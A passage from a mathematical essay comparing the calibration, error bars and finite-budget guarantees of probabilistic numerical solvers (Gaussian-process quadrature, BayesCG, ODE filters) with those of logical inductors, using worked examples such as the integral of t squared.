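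Their alternative, IterGP, treats the solution of the linear system as another unknown. Let $\hat K$ be the matrix of covariances between the data, including any measurement noise, and $k_t$ the list of covariances between the data and the function's value at $t$. At each step the program chooses a weighted combination of the data, multiplies $\hat K$ by the vector of weights, and updates a normal distribution over the solution. After $i$ steps it has an approximation $C_i$ to $\hat K^{-1}$. The variance of the function at $t$ is then

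$$\underbrace{k(t,t) - k_t^{\top}\hat K^{-1}k_t}_{\text{mathematical}} \;+\; \underbrace{k_t^{\top}\big(\hat K^{-1} - C_i\big)k_t}_{\text{computational}} \;=\; k(t,t) - k_t^{\top}C_i\,k_t .$$

The mathematical part of the uncertainty comes from having only finitely many data, and would remain after unlimited computation. The computational part comes from unfinished algebra, and reaches 0 after $n$ steps. Computing either part alone would require the inverse of $\hat K$, but the inverse cancels out of their sum, so the program can compute the total uncertainty exactly. The amount of computation this takes grows with the square of the number of data.

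The idea carries over to the integral of $t^2$. Suppose the solver has stored the values at 2/5 and 4/5 but has processed only the value at 4/5. Its estimate is 0.384, with a variance of 0.0453, of which 0.0133 is mathematical and 0.0320 computational. Processing the value at 2/5 changes the estimate to 0.320 and leaves only the mathematical variance. The solver could have reached the same result in one step by processing just the sum of the two values, because the final estimate weights them equally. It would then have no computational uncertainty about the integral, but its estimate of the function's height at 2/5 would still have a standard deviation of 0.28. That uncertainty is logical in the strict sense, because the solver's stored data already determine the height.

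The credences remain coherent at every step. As Wenger and colleagues point out, the result is the same as conditioning the original prior on the chosen combinations of the data instead of on the data themselves. All the answers still come from one distribution, which reflects less information than the computer has stored.

IterGP accounts for uncertainty about the inverse of a large matrix, but it still treats each multiplication by $\hat K$ as exact, along with the small calculations that turn the results into $C_i$. Updating a prior over those operations would require further arithmetic, which would also have to be treated as exact.

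## Calibration: averaged over what

Calibration compares credences with the truth on average over some collection of claims. An inductor averages over an endless sequence of sentences that a fast program writes out, while a solver averages over all the problems its prior might generate, weighted by their prior probability. A solver can be perfectly calibrated over its prior and still misjudge its error in the same direction on every problem its user cares about.

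### Frequencies along a sequence

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors have a property called recurring calibration. It applies to any efficiently computable sequence of sentences $\phi_1, \phi_2, \ldots$, each of which the theory either proves or refutes. We select the days $n$ on which the inductor's price for $\phi_n$ lies between two bounds, say 0.79 and 0.81, with soft edges so that the selection varies continuously with the price. If the selection never runs out and the share of true sentences in it converges, the limit lies between 0.79 and 0.81. If the share does not converge, it still comes arbitrarily close to that range infinitely often.

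Calibration of this kind is easy to fake. Suppose every even-numbered sentence in a sequence is true and every odd-numbered one is false. A reasoner who prices them all at 50 cents is perfectly calibrated, but anyone who buys only the even-numbered ones doubles their money. A stronger theorem, recurring unbiasedness, excludes this. Let $w_1, w_2, \ldots$ be weights between 0 and 1 with an infinite sum. An efficient program must be able to generate them, and they may depend continuously on the market prices. Let $T_i$ be 1 if $\phi_i$ is a theorem and 0 if it is refutable. Then the average bias

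$$b_n = \frac{\sum_{i\le n} w_i\,\big(\mathbb{P}_i(\phi_i) - T_i\big)}{\sum_{i\le n} w_i}$$

comes arbitrarily close to 0 infinitely often, and if it converges, its limit is 0. Weights that pick out the even-numbered sentences give the reasoner in the example a bias of −0.5 forever, so she is not a logical inductor. Weights that pick out the prices near 80 cents lead back to recurring calibration. Garrabrant and his co-authors also prove versions for expectations, which cover an inductor's estimates for a sequence of integrals.

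Roughly, the theorem holds because a trader could profit from a lasting bias. If $b_n$ stayed above some $\varepsilon > 0$ from a certain day on, a trader could sell $w_i$ shares of each $\phi_i$ and gain at least $\varepsilon$ per share on average. If the bias keeps changing sign, this strategy isn't assured a profit, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that $b_n$ converges.

Garrabrant and colleagues construct a sequence of sentences, called "clusters", in which the fraction of true sentences probably doesn't converge. The first sentence is the claim that a certain digit of π is even. The next 10 are all equivalent to one claim about a later digit, the next 100 to a claim about a third digit, and so on. The positions of these digits follow the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that nobody could compute more than the first few digits. A reasoner who can't predict the digits should give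 each later sentence a credence of 50%.

Her record will look badly calibrated. Each cluster contains more than nine times as many sentences as all the earlier clusters together, so when a cluster ends, more than 90% of the sentences so far are true if its digit is even, and fewer than 10% if its digit is odd. Her constant forecast of 50% is therefore off by more than 40 percentage points at the end of every cluster. It matches the running frequency only briefly, when a run of false sentences offsets an earlier run of true ones or the reverse. She has still made no mistake, because the billion sentences in the tenth cluster all depend on one digit and so amount to a single coin toss, but they are counted as a billion separate tosses.

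One could try to correct for this by checking her conditional credences, such as her credence in a sentence given the truth values of all the earlier ones. Garrabrant et al. doubt that this would help. The first $n-1$ sentences have $2^{n-1}$ possible combinations of truth values, so calculating the unconditional credence in $\phi_n$ would require combining that many conditional credences, and small errors in them would make the result useless.

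*Logical Induction* instead counts only sentences on which the inductor could have had feedback. Its theorem of unbiasedness from feedback states that $b_n$ does converge to 0 if the weights select a subsequence sparse enough that a polynomial-time program can determine whether each selected sentence is true before the inductor has to assign a probability to the next. In "clusters", after the first few digits, such a subsequence contains at most one sentence per cluster and skips most clusters, because computing one digit takes far longer than reaching the next cluster.

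### Digits that look random

Unbiasedness constrains averages of prices. For sequences that no efficient method can predict, Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price on day $n$ itself converges to the right number. They call a sequence of decidable sentences pseudorandom with frequency $p$ if its frequency of truth tends to $p$ under every choice of weights described above. In other words, no efficient rule can pick out a subsequence that is true more often or less often than the rest, even if the rule consults the market. For such a sequence,

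$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\mathbb{P}_n(\phi_n) = p .$$

If the price were below $p-\varepsilon$ on infinitely many days, the sentences selected by weighting those days would be true with frequency $p$, and a trader who bought them would gain at least $\varepsilon$ per share on average.

Let $\phi_n$ be "the $10^n$th digit of π is a 7". If this sequence is pseudorandom with frequency one in ten, an inductor's price for $\phi_n$ on day $n$ tends to 0.1. The condition is plausible, but nobody has shown that 7 makes up a tenth of those digits. The price of each $\phi_n$ eventually moves to 0 or 1, after the deductive process has output the digit. The introduction described a reasoner who always gives each digit 10% without knowing anything about π. An inductor's prices would move away from 10% if a fast method of computing the digits existed, because some trader would use the method and push the prices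 towards the truth.

"Clusters" does not meet this definition of pseudorandomness, since its frequency of truth never settles. A more general theorem covers it by allowing only patient weightings, whose total weight between day $n$ and some much later day $f(n)$ stays below a fixed bound. If $f(n)$ is late enough for a program to have decided $\phi_n$, a patient weighting can't count a whole cluster before its truth is known. Under such weightings the frequency of truth in "clusters" is one half, assuming that the digits are unpredictable, and the theorem then implies that the price of $\phi_n$ on day $n$ tends to 50 cents. An inductor therefore behaves like the good reasoner and has a record that looks equally bad.

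### Problems drawn from the prior

A solver's calibration is averaged over draws from a prior, not over a sequence. *Testing whether a Learning Procedure is Calibrated* (Cockayne, Graham and colleagues, 2020) defines it for any procedure that turns data into a probability distribution. One draws the unknown from the prior, generates the data from it, runs the procedure, and notes the percentile of the resulting distribution at which the truth lies. The procedure is strongly calibrated if these percentiles are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, both for the unknown and for any suitable numerical summary of it. A 95% interval then contains the truth in 95% of draws.

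A Bayesian solver passes this test automatically, because the test draws its problems from the same prior that the solver conditions. With the Wiener prior of the earlier example and $n$ evaluations, the error in the integral is normally distributed over the draws for every $n$, including $n=1$. Its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is exactly the posterior standard deviation, $1/\big(\sqrt3\,(2n+1)\big)$.

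Very poor procedures can also be strongly calibrated. One example ignores the data and always returns the prior, here $0 \pm 0.58$. Another conditions on a fixed part of its data and discards the rest. Cockayne and colleagues conclude that calibration alone can't justify using a procedure, and that the user also has to ask how much it learns from the data.

They also define a weaker condition that is easier to test because it requires only samples from the procedure's output. A procedure is weakly calibrated if its output distributions, averaged over problems drawn from the prior, equal the prior. Their cautionary example is "mirror Bayes", which flips the sign of the datum before applying Bayes' theorem. An integral solver can do the same. Given one evaluation $a$ at $t=2/3$, the correct posterior has mean $\tfrac23 a$ and variance $1/27$, while a mirror solver returns mean $-\tfrac23 a$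 with the same variance. Over the prior, $\tfrac23 a$ has variance $8/27$, so the average output has variance $8/27 + 1/27 = 1/3$, the same as the prior. The mirror solver is therefore weakly calibrated, but for $t^2$ it returns $-0.296 \pm 0.192$, more than three standard deviations from the true value of 1/3.

In classical statistics, an interval's coverage is how often it contains one fixed truth when the experimenter repeats a noisy measurement. Cockayne and colleagues note that no procedure can be expected to have correct coverage for every fixed truth. This kind of coverage makes little sense for a solver, because the values of a given function contain no noise. Every repetition returns the same interval, which contains the integral either always or never.

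### Too cautious on one function, too confident on another

On the function $t^2$, the Wiener solver's error of $1/\big(3(2n+1)^2\big)$ shrinks faster than its posterior standard deviation:

$$\frac{\text{error}}{\text{standard deviation}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt3\,(2n+1)} .$$

The ratio is 0.19 at $n=1$, 0.12 at $n=2$ and 0.08 at $n=3$, and it tends to 0. The error bars therefore overstate the error by a larger factor as the solver does more work.

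We can treat the solver's credences as prices, as we do with an inductor's. The solver's posterior is normal, so at every $n$ it gives a credence of 0.08 to the claim that the truth lies within 0.1 standard deviations of the estimate. If a trader buys one share of this claim about $t^2$ for 8 cents at each $n$, and each claim is settled before the next purchase, the trader loses the first two bets and wins all the others. After 100 bets the trader is 90 dollars ahead, and was never more than 16 cents behind.

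The trader exploits these prices in the sense that the logical induction criterion rules out. A fast program can list the claims, and from $n=3$ on they are theorems of any theory that can define integrals. By provability induction, an inductor's price for the $n$th claim on day $n$ therefore tends to \$1. The solver's calibration theorem is still true, since the truth lies within 0.1 standard deviations of the estimate for 8% of functions drawn from the Wiener prior, but $t^2$ is much smoother than those functions.

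The opposite failure needs a function that oscillates in step with the evaluation points. At the points $t_i = 2i/(2n+1)$, the function

$$g_n(t) = \sin^2\!\left(\frac{(2n+1)\,\pi t}{2}\right)$$

is always 0. The solver therefore estimates its integral as 0, but the true value is ½ for every $n$. The error is 2.6 standard deviations at $n=1$, 4.3 at $n=2$ and 18 at $n=10$. An error of 4.3 standard deviations or more occurs in about one in 67,000 draws from the prior. A trader who sells "the truth lies within two standard deviations" about $g_n$ for 95 cents wins every time, whereas an inductor's price for that sequence tends to 0.

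A solver could not fix this by using the computed values better. The function that is 0 everywhere produces the same data as $g_n$, so a solver has to return the same distribution for both. If the distribution is wide enough to make ½ plausible, it is far too wide for the zero function.

An inductor's calibration also fails on some collections of claims. Suppose somebody with a much faster computer finds every $n$ for which the $10^n$th digit of π is a 7, and checks the inductor's prices only for the claims that those digits are 7s. If the digits are pseudorandom, the prices are near 10 cents even though every claim is true. The theorems don't apply to this selection because no efficient program can make it. An inductor's calibration thus depends on how hard it was to choose the claims, whereas a solver's depends on whether its problems resemble draws from the prior. For example, an engineer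 can easily choose smooth functions to integrate, but a solver with a Brownian motion prior will be miscalibrated on them because they don't resemble Brownian paths.

### Fitting the scale of the prior

A defender of solvers can reply that nobody has to keep the scale of the Wiener prior at 1. Multiplying the prior covariance by $\sigma^2$ changes only the error bars, so the user can choose $\sigma$ after looking at the computed values. The most common method is maximum likelihood, which chooses the scale that makes the computed values most probable. For the Wiener prior, with $t_0 = a_0 = 0$, this gives

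$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{(a_i-a_{i-1})^2}{t_i-t_{i-1}} .$$

Each term compares the squared change in the function over one step with the change that Brownian motion would lead one to expect.

On $t^2$ the sum works out to $\hat\sigma^2 = 8(2n-1)/\big(3(2n+1)^2\big)$. The ratio of the error to the new standard deviation is then

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{16n-8}} \approx \frac{1}{4\sqrt n}.$$

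The solver's error bars still become too wide, but more slowly. Now the trader who pays 8 cents starts winning only at $n=7$, and wins every time from then on.

Naslidnyk, Kanagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Scale Parameter Estimators for Gaussian Process Interpolation*, explain why maximum likelihood adjusts too little. For any function with a continuous derivative, $n\hat\sigma^2$ tends to the integral of the squared derivative, which is 4/3 for $t^2$, so the fitted variance falls as $1/n$ however smooth the function is. They recommend leave-one-out cross-validation, which removes each value in turn, predicts it from the others, and sets the scale so that the squared prediction errors match their predicted variances on average. On $t^2$ this considerably changes the ratio of the error to the standard deviation.

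| Evaluations | Scale fixed at 1 | Maximum likelihood | Cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.115 | 0.204 | 0.195 |
| 10 | 0.027 | 0.081 | 0.152 |
| 100 | 0.003 | 0.025 | 0.145 |

With cross-validation, the ratio of the error to the standard deviation tends to $\sqrt3/12$, or about 0.144. The two now shrink at the same rate, but the standard deviation is still about seven times the error. A trader who pays 16 cents for "the truth lies within 0.2 standard deviations" wins at every $n$ from 2 on.

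Naslidnyk and colleagues illustrate the two methods on random functions that are rougher or smoother than Brownian motion. On a rougher one, maximum likelihood raised the variance scale from 1 to 3.73 and cross-validation to 4.75, so both roughly doubled the width of the error bars. On a smoother one, maximum likelihood lowered the scale to 0.067 and cross-validation to 0.019. The error bars from cross-validation looked about right, and those from maximum likelihood were almost twice as wide. Smoothness here is the number of derivatives a function has, with fractions allowed, and Brownian motion has smoothness ½. The theorems suggest that maximum likelihood can adapt to functions of smoothness up to 1, and cross-validation up to 3/2.

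These ranges refer to error bars for the height of the function between evaluation points, and a scale that suits heights may not suit integrals. After 100 evaluations of $t^2$ with cross-validation, the error is only 0.025 standard deviations for the height halfway between two neighbouring points, but 0.145 for the integral. Most of the fitted scale comes from the last point, which the solver predicts without a neighbour on its right. If the user leaves that point out of the fit, the error in the height is a sensible 0.35 standard deviations, but the error in the integral is 2 standard deviations after 100 evaluations and about 20 after 10,000.

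The prior causes this conflict. Under Brownian motion, the errors in different gaps are independent and mostly cancel in the integral. For $t^2$, the straight lines between known points lie above the curve in every gap, so those errors add up. The flat last stretch errs in the other direction but doesn't offset them exactly. Changing $\sigma$ doesn't change how the prior relates one gap to another. Naslidnyk and colleagues propose a variant called interior cross-validation that adapts to still smoother functions, but better error bars for heights don't guarantee better ones for integrals.

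Fitting the scale makes the other failure worse. All the computed values of $g_n$ are 0, so both methods set $\sigma$ to 0 and the solver returns an integral of 0 with complete certainty.

For a fixed function, fitting the prior's scale by maximum likelihood limits how overconfident a solver can become as $n$ grows. Karvonen, Wynne and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation and Uncertainty Quantification for Gaussian Process Approximation*, call a solver asymptotically overconfident on a function if the ratio of error to standard deviation tends to infinity, and asymptotically underconfident if it tends to 0. They prove that, for the Wiener prior with its scale fitted this way, the ratio grows no faster than $\sqrt n$ if the function starts at 0, has a square-integrable derivative, and is nonzero at some point that remains among the evaluation points. They call this "slowly"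 overconfident at worst, and their experiments suggest that the bound is too pessimistic.

Similar bounds hold for a family of smoother priors when the function is rougher than the prior assumes. Maximum likelihood then raises the scale as evaluations accumulate. With a fixed scale, the overconfidence can grow much faster. Multiplying the fitted scale by $\sqrt n$ would rule out overconfidence in the square-integrable case, but Karvonen and colleagues doubt that this has a statistical justification. For $t^2$, the extra factor would reduce the ratio from about $1/(4\sqrt n)$ to about $1/(4n)$.

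They call a solver asymptotically honest on a function if it is neither overconfident nor underconfident in the limit. They acknowledge that this is a weak requirement, which does not constrain the error bars at any particular $n$. The cross-validated solver is honest in this sense about the integral of $t^2$, since its ratio tends to 0.144, but the trader with 16 cents still beats it.

### Testing solvers in practice

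Most solvers are too complicated for such exact calculations, so researchers draw simulated problems whose answers they know and count how often the solver's intervals contain the truth. Suppose a programming error halves all the standard deviations of a calibrated solver. Its 95% intervals then contain the truth in only 67% of problems drawn from the prior, and a test with 100 problems will almost certainly reveal the mistake. Subtler faults are harder to detect, because even a calibrated solver's intervals typically contain the truth in 91 to 99 of 100 problems. *Calibration Assessment for Nested Uncertainty Sets* (2026) observes that calibration studies rarely account for this sampling uncertainty formally, and it replaces the raw count with a posterior distribution for the true coverage at every level of confidence.

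The choice of summary matters too. Engineers who test filtering algorithms often average the squared ratio of error to standard deviation over many problems, which should give about 1. At $n=2$, the Wiener solver's squared ratio is 0.013 on $t^2$ and 18.75 on $g_2$. A test set with eighteen functions like $t^2$ and one like $g_2$ would average 1.00, although the error bars are badly wrong on all nineteen. Cockayne and colleagues report critics' objection that this statistic penalises overconfidence much more heavily than underconfidence, but are not sure that this is a fault, since most users prefer an overly cautious estimate to an overconfident one.

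BayesCG, the Bayesian version of conjugate gradients, is only approximately Bayesian because of how it treats its search directions, so it need not be strictly calibrated. Reid, Ipsen and colleagues (2022) confirm that it is not in *Statistical Properties of the Probabilistic Numeric Linear Solver BayesCG*. They propose two statistical tests that any calibrated solver must pass, though an uncalibrated one may pass them too. Using an approximation to a special prior that takes little computation, BayesCG behaved much like a calibrated solver on these tests and was only slightly overconfident.

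*Randomised Postiterations for Calibrated BayesCG* (2025) improves on a related method that calculates error bars by running extra iterations after it has found its estimate. Randomising these iterations improved calibration in experiments. Some of the experiments used the solver's output in a further inference, such as working out the causes of observed effects. When computation was limited, using part of it to improve the error bars gave better results in these inferences than using all of it on the estimate.

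The method is still faulty when it stops the extra iterations early, because it gives zero probability to any error in certain directions where the estimate is still wrong. The fitted Wiener solver is similarly certain about $g_n$, and in both cases any error is infinitely many standard deviations. The definition of strong calibration doesn't handle such cases well either, because it assumes that the output gives some probability to every region of possible solutions. Once a solver has used some of the equations exactly, it rules out every solution that violates them.

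For differential equations, the usual method is again to fit the scale of the prior by a form of maximum likelihood. An ODE filter predicts the mismatch between the two sides of the equation, and the fit compares these predictions with the required value of 0. In the earlier example $x'=x$, with the equation imposed only at $t=1$, the filter predicted a mismatch of −1 with variance 1/3, so the fitted variance scale is $(-1)^2/(1/3)=3$. This raises the standard deviation for $x(1)$ from 0.5 to 0.87, although the original was already larger than the actual error of 0.22.

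Fischer, Schmidt and Hennig (2026), in *Stable and Calibrated Latent Force ODE Filters*, show that this way of fitting fails when part of the equation is unknown. Engineers may want to infer the wind load on a bridge, for example, from a few measurements of how the bridge moves. A latent force ODE filter estimates the motion and the force together, using a separate prior for each. The scale $\sigma_x^2$ of the prior for the motion then has two functions. It sets the width of the error bars, as before, but it also controls how strictly the filter enforces the equation. In a simplified single step, the filter weights each possible force $u$ by a factor

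$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{E(u)}{2\sigma_x^2}\right),$$

where $E(u)$ measures how badly the force fits the equation under the prior for the motion, before the filter has used any measurements. If $\sigma_x^2$ is very small, this factor outweighs the measurements. If it is very large, the motion can follow the measurements without any help from the force, and the filter learns nothing about the force.

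They demonstrate both failures on a simulated Duffing oscillator, a spring whose stiffness depends on how far it is stretched. When they set $\sigma_x^2$ to a hundred-millionth of their preferred value, the estimated motion missed the measurements over the first part of the experiment, yet its error bars were narrow. With a value a million times too large, the error bars for the force stayed as wide as before any measurement. The usual fit to the mismatches chooses too small a value. The filter sets those mismatches to zero by assumption. Fischer and colleagues consider this harmless when the zeros only help to solve the equation, but not when they also count as evidence for calibration.

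The rule sets the scale $\sigma_x^2$ to the value at which the measurements are expected to reduce uncertainty about the force the most, given the equation. In the oscillator test, the filter had the correct settings for the force, and only $\sigma_x^2$ varied. For every spacing of the time steps, the rule picked a value in the range where the error in the force was lowest. On three simulated nonlinear systems, the full method recovered the force each time from a single starting guess. Under this rule, $\sigma_x^2$ is no longer simply a measure of numerical error, so calibration results for ordinary ODE filters do not carry over.

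## What each model guarantees at a finite budget

If a reasoner knows how steep an integrand can get, she can bound a numerical solver's error after any number of evaluations, but the logical induction criterion doesn't bound how wrong her credences can be when she stops computing. The particular algorithm that satisfies the criterion does bound how many mistakes a given trader can profit from, though this helps mainly with claims that the theorem prover settles quickly.

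### Timely learning without a date

Garrabrant and colleagues describe prices that run ahead of the prover as correct "in a timely manner". An inductor assigns the probabilities $p_n$ to the sentences $\phi_n$ in a timely manner if for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a day $N$ such that

$$|\mathbb{P}_n(\phi_n) - p_n| < \varepsilon \quad \text{for all } n > N .$$

The definition doesn't limit $N$, or how fast $N$ grows as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. A market that prices the first $10^{100}$ sentences of a sequence at random and the rest correctly still meets the definition. If the limiting prices follow the pattern $p_n$, then for large $n$ the inductor prices $\phi_n$ close to $p_n$ on day $n$ and on every later day, so it keeps a pattern once it has learned it.

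It would help to be able to calculate $N$, but no program can do so in general. Suppose a program $f$ took any sentence $\phi$ and any $\varepsilon$ and returned a day after which the price of $\phi$ stays above $1 - \varepsilon$, provided that $\phi$ is a theorem. Then one could find out whether an arbitrary sentence $\phi$ is provable by running two searches side by side:

- One search goes through all possible proofs and stops when it finds a proof of $\phi$.
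- The other goes through all pairs of whole numbers $b$ and $n$, and stops when $n > f(\phi, 1/b)$ and $\mathbb{P}_n(\phi) \le 1 - 1/b$.

If $\phi$ is a theorem, the search for a proof succeeds, and the search through prices never stops, because by the definition of $f$ the price is never that low on such a late day. If $\phi$ is not a theorem, the search for a proof never stops. But an inductor's price for an unprovable sentence cannot tend to 1, so for some $b$ it is below $1 - 1/b$ on all sufficiently late days, and the search through prices stops. Exactly one search stops in each case, so running both would decide whether $\phi$ is provable. No program can decide this for every sentence of a theory that can describe computations, so $f$ cannot exist.

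Garrabrant and colleagues prove this proposition for every logical inductor, and it also applies to the $N$ in provability induction. If $\phi$ is a theorem, then $\phi, \phi, \phi, \ldots$ is an efficient sequence of theorems, and its $N$ is the kind of day that $f$ would have to return.

The proposition allows a computable bound for a restricted class of sentences, such as claims about digits of π, and it is easy to build an inductor that has one. We can start with a prover that has run for $n$ steps by day $n$ and any inductor over its output, then change the price of each published theorem to \$1. The changed market is still a logical inductor. Nobody can win or lose by trading a published theorem at \$1, and an efficient trader that exploited the other prices could exploit the original market with the same trades, since it can rerun the prover to see which prices have changed. A program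 can find the day on which the prover settles a claim about a digit by running the prover until it does so, and from that day on the price of a true claim is exactly \$1.

This bound is almost useless, because anyone who waits that long can get the answer from the prover. A useful bound would guarantee accurate prices before the proof. Garrabrant and colleagues expect a trade-off between an inductor's daily running time and how fast its prices converge, but they leave the size of the trade-off as an open problem. They don't give a running time for their own algorithm, because the running time depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and candidate prices.

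### Counting the algorithm's mistakes

Garrabrant and colleagues state no finite bound on what a trader can gain, but two steps of their existence proof yield one. The firm that pools all the traders gains less than \$1 in total. It gives trader $k$ with a budget of $b$ dollars the weight $2^{-k-b}$, and its other holdings can lose at most \$2. If $G$ is the gain of this budgeted trader by some day, valued in any world that is plausible on that day, then

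$$2^{-k-b}\,G - 2 < 1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad G < 3 \cdot 2^{k+b} .$$

The inequality holds on every day, so it applies to a reasoner who stops now.

For example, suppose the hundredth trader on the list watches a sequence of theorems from day 100. It buys one share whenever the price is 90 cents or less, then waits for the prover to publish that theorem before it buys again. It never risks more than a dollar, so a budget of $b = 1$ doesn't restrict it, and it gains at least 10 cents from each mistake. The bound on its gain is $3 \cdot 2^{101}$, or about $7.6 \times 10^{30}$ dollars, which allows about $8 \times 10^{31}$ mistakes, or one a day for more than $10^{19}$ times the present age of the universe.

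That figure is so large partly because the trader never reinvests its winnings. Suppose it starts with one dollar and always buys as many shares as it has dollars. Each mistake then multiplies its money by at least 1.1, and the same inequality gives

$$1.1^M < 1 + 3 \cdot 2^{101}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad M \le 746 .$$

From day 100 on, the algorithm can therefore underprice these theorems at most 746 times by ten cents or more, if the prover settles each one before the next comes up. Smoothing the threshold at 90 cents, as the continuity rule requires, doesn't affect the count. A trader one place further down the list can find about seven more mistakes.

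This is consistent with the proposition about $f$, because the inequality limits how many mistakes occur but not when the last one occurs. The inequality also holds only for this algorithm, since another logical inductor could make a billion such mistakes before it starts to follow the algorithm's prices.

The count is much less useful when proofs are slow, because the trader's money is tied up until they arrive. In the earlier example, the prover needed $10^{n-1}$ days for $\phi_n$. A trader that buys $\phi_{100}$ on day 100 therefore waits about $10^{99}$ days to be paid, and in the meantime it can't profit much from other theorems that the market underprices. Slow proofs are also the case where provability induction was most attractive, because the market can assign high prices to theorems long before the prover reaches them.

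Another difficulty is that trader $k$ doesn't start trading until day $k$. If the algorithm lists programs in order of length, a typical program of 100 bits is near position $2^{100}$ and starts trading after about $10^{30}$ days. A designer could instead admit all programs of up to $n$ bits on day $n$ and weight each one by its length. With suitable weights, a reinvesting trader of 100 bits could find about 840 mistakes from day 100 on. But on that day the algorithm would have to run more than $10^{30}$ traders. This is one form of the trade-off between running time and convergence. A market that only has to withstand a few chosen traders avoids most of it.

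### A solver's error bound

The solver's guarantee comes from interpreting its posterior standard deviation as a worst-case error over a fixed class of functions, which makes it relevant to a single integrand. *Gaussian Processes and Kernel Methods* (2018) distinguishes this from the Bayesian interpretation, in which the posterior variance is an average squared error over functions drawn from the posterior. The solver's calibration is based on the Bayesian interpretation.

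Every covariance function determines such a class, called its reproducing kernel Hilbert space, along with a norm $\lVert f \rVert$ that measures the size of each function in it. For the Wiener prior on $[0,1]$, the class contains the functions that start at 0 and have a square-integrable slope, and

$$\lVert f \rVert^2 = \int_0^1 f'(t)^2\,dt .$$

The norm is thus a kind of average steepness. Mahsereci and Karvonen show that the posterior standard deviation of the integral equals the largest error that the solver makes on any function with a norm of at most 1. Doubling a function doubles the error, so if the prior has mean zero, every function in the class satisfies

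$$|\text{error}| \le \lVert f \rVert \times \text{posterior standard deviation} .$$

In the Wiener example, we can check this by hand. The $n$ evaluation points are $h = 2/(2n+1)$ apart, and the estimate is $h$ times the sum of the computed values. Because $f$ starts at 0, each of its values is the integral of its slope up to that point. Writing both the true integral and the estimate in terms of the slope gives

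$$\int_0^1 f(t)\,dt - h\sum_{i=1}^n f(t_i) = \int_0^1 r(t)\,f'(t)\,dt ,$$

where $r(t)$ is $1 - t$ minus $h$ times the number of evaluation points to the right of $t$. Its graph is a sawtooth that falls from $h/2$ to $-h/2$ in each gap and jumps back up at the next point. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the right-hand side is at most $\lVert f \rVert$ times the square root of $\int r^2$. That integral works out to $h^2/12$, which is the posterior variance. The error reaches the bound when the slope of $f$ is proportional to $r$. Such a function is a row of equal arches that come down to 0 at every evaluation point.

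The function $t^2$ has norm $\sqrt{4/3} \approx 1.155$. The oscillating function $g_n$ from the discussion of calibration is also 0 at every evaluation point and has norm $(2n+1)\pi/\sqrt8$.

| Function | Evaluations | Standard deviation | Norm | Bound on error | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $t^2$ | 1 | 0.192 | 1.155 | 0.222 | 0.037 |
| $t^2$ | 10 | 0.027 | 1.155 | 0.032 | 0.0008 |
| $g_1$ | 1 | 0.192 | 3.33 | 0.64 | 0.5 |
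| $g_{10}$ | 10 | 0.027 | 23.3 | 0.64 | 0.5 |

The error on $g_{10}$ was 18 standard deviations, but it is within the bound because the norm of $g_{10}$ is large. The bound stays at 0.64 for every $n$, since the norm of $g_n$ grows as fast as the standard deviation shrinks. For $t^2$ the bound holds but is loose. A user who knows the norm needs 67 evaluations to guarantee an error below 0.005, although four would be enough to achieve it.

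The guarantee also applies to non-Bayesian methods. *Convergence guarantees for kernel-based quadrature rules in misspecified settings* (2016) derives a bound of the same form for any weighted sum of function values. The solver's contribution is to choose the weights that minimize the worst-case error for the given points.

### Where the norm comes from

The computed values give only a lower bound on the integrand's norm. The solver's posterior mean has the smallest norm of all functions that pass through those values, so the integrand's norm is at least as large. For $t^2$, this bound is 0.54 after one evaluation, 0.80 after two and 1.07 after ten, compared with a true norm of 1.155. For $g_n$, it is 0 for every $n$. No number of values can give an upper bound, because a function can have a narrow spike of any height between two evaluation points.

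The user therefore has to get an upper limit on the norm from something other than the data, such as the integrand's formula, which the solver's prior leaves out. The integrand of $F$ from the introduction is $\exp(-\sin^2(3x) - x^2)$. Its slope is $-(3\sin 6x + 2x)$ times the function, so the slope is at most $(3 + 2|x|)\,e^{-x^2}$ in absolute value. Squaring this bound, integrating it and taking the square root gives a norm of at most 4.31.

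Multiplying by the standard deviations, 0.71 with seven points and 0.35 with thirteen, gives error bounds of 3.04 and 1.52 for the trapezoidal estimates of $F$. The actual errors were 0.61 and 0.06. The bounds are crude, but the user can make them as tight as she likes by adding points. With 1,828 equally spaced points, the error is certain to be below 0.01, and a computer that evaluates the function in nanoseconds can compute the estimate in microseconds.

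A user who took the Wiener prior literally could not rely on this guarantee, because Brownian paths are too jagged to have a slope and so fall outside the class on which the bound holds. Mahsereci and Karvonen warn that, under fairly mild assumptions, a function drawn from a Gaussian process prior has probability 0 of lying in that prior's own class. The solver's error bound therefore holds for each function in the class, while its calibration holds on average over functions outside it.

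Outside the class, the standard deviation need not be related to the error, though it may still be a reasonable guide. The bound doesn't apply to $\sqrt t$, for example, because its slope is infinite at 0 and the square of the slope has no finite integral. But the solver's error on $\sqrt t$ is 0.122 after one evaluation and 0.006 after ten, within one standard deviation both times.

### How fast the bound shrinks

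If the prior stays fixed, a further evaluation never increases the posterior variance of the integral. The solver could give the new value a weight of 0 and keep its old worst-case error, so the best weights do at least as well. The guarantee no longer holds if the user refits the prior's scale along the way, because a new value may show that the integrand is much rougher than it seemed.

A contraction rate measures how quickly the whole posterior distribution gathers around the truth. In the Wiener example, the estimate is within $\lVert f \rVert$ standard deviations of the true integral, and the posterior puts just over 95% of its probability within two standard deviations of the estimate. So at least 95% of the posterior probability lies within

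$$\frac{\lVert f \rVert + 2}{\sqrt3\,(2n+1)}$$

of the truth, for every $n$ and every function in the class. For $t^2$ after ten evaluations, this distance is 0.087. The rate is $1/n$, and unlike the inductor's $N$, all the constants are explicit once the user knows the norm.

The rate also depends on the quantity being estimated. *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2025) gives the corresponding bound for a function's value at a single point. Halfway between two evaluation points, the Wiener solver's standard deviation for that value is $\sqrt h/2$, which shrinks only as $1/\sqrt n$. After ten evaluations it is still 0.154, more than five times the standard deviation for the integral.

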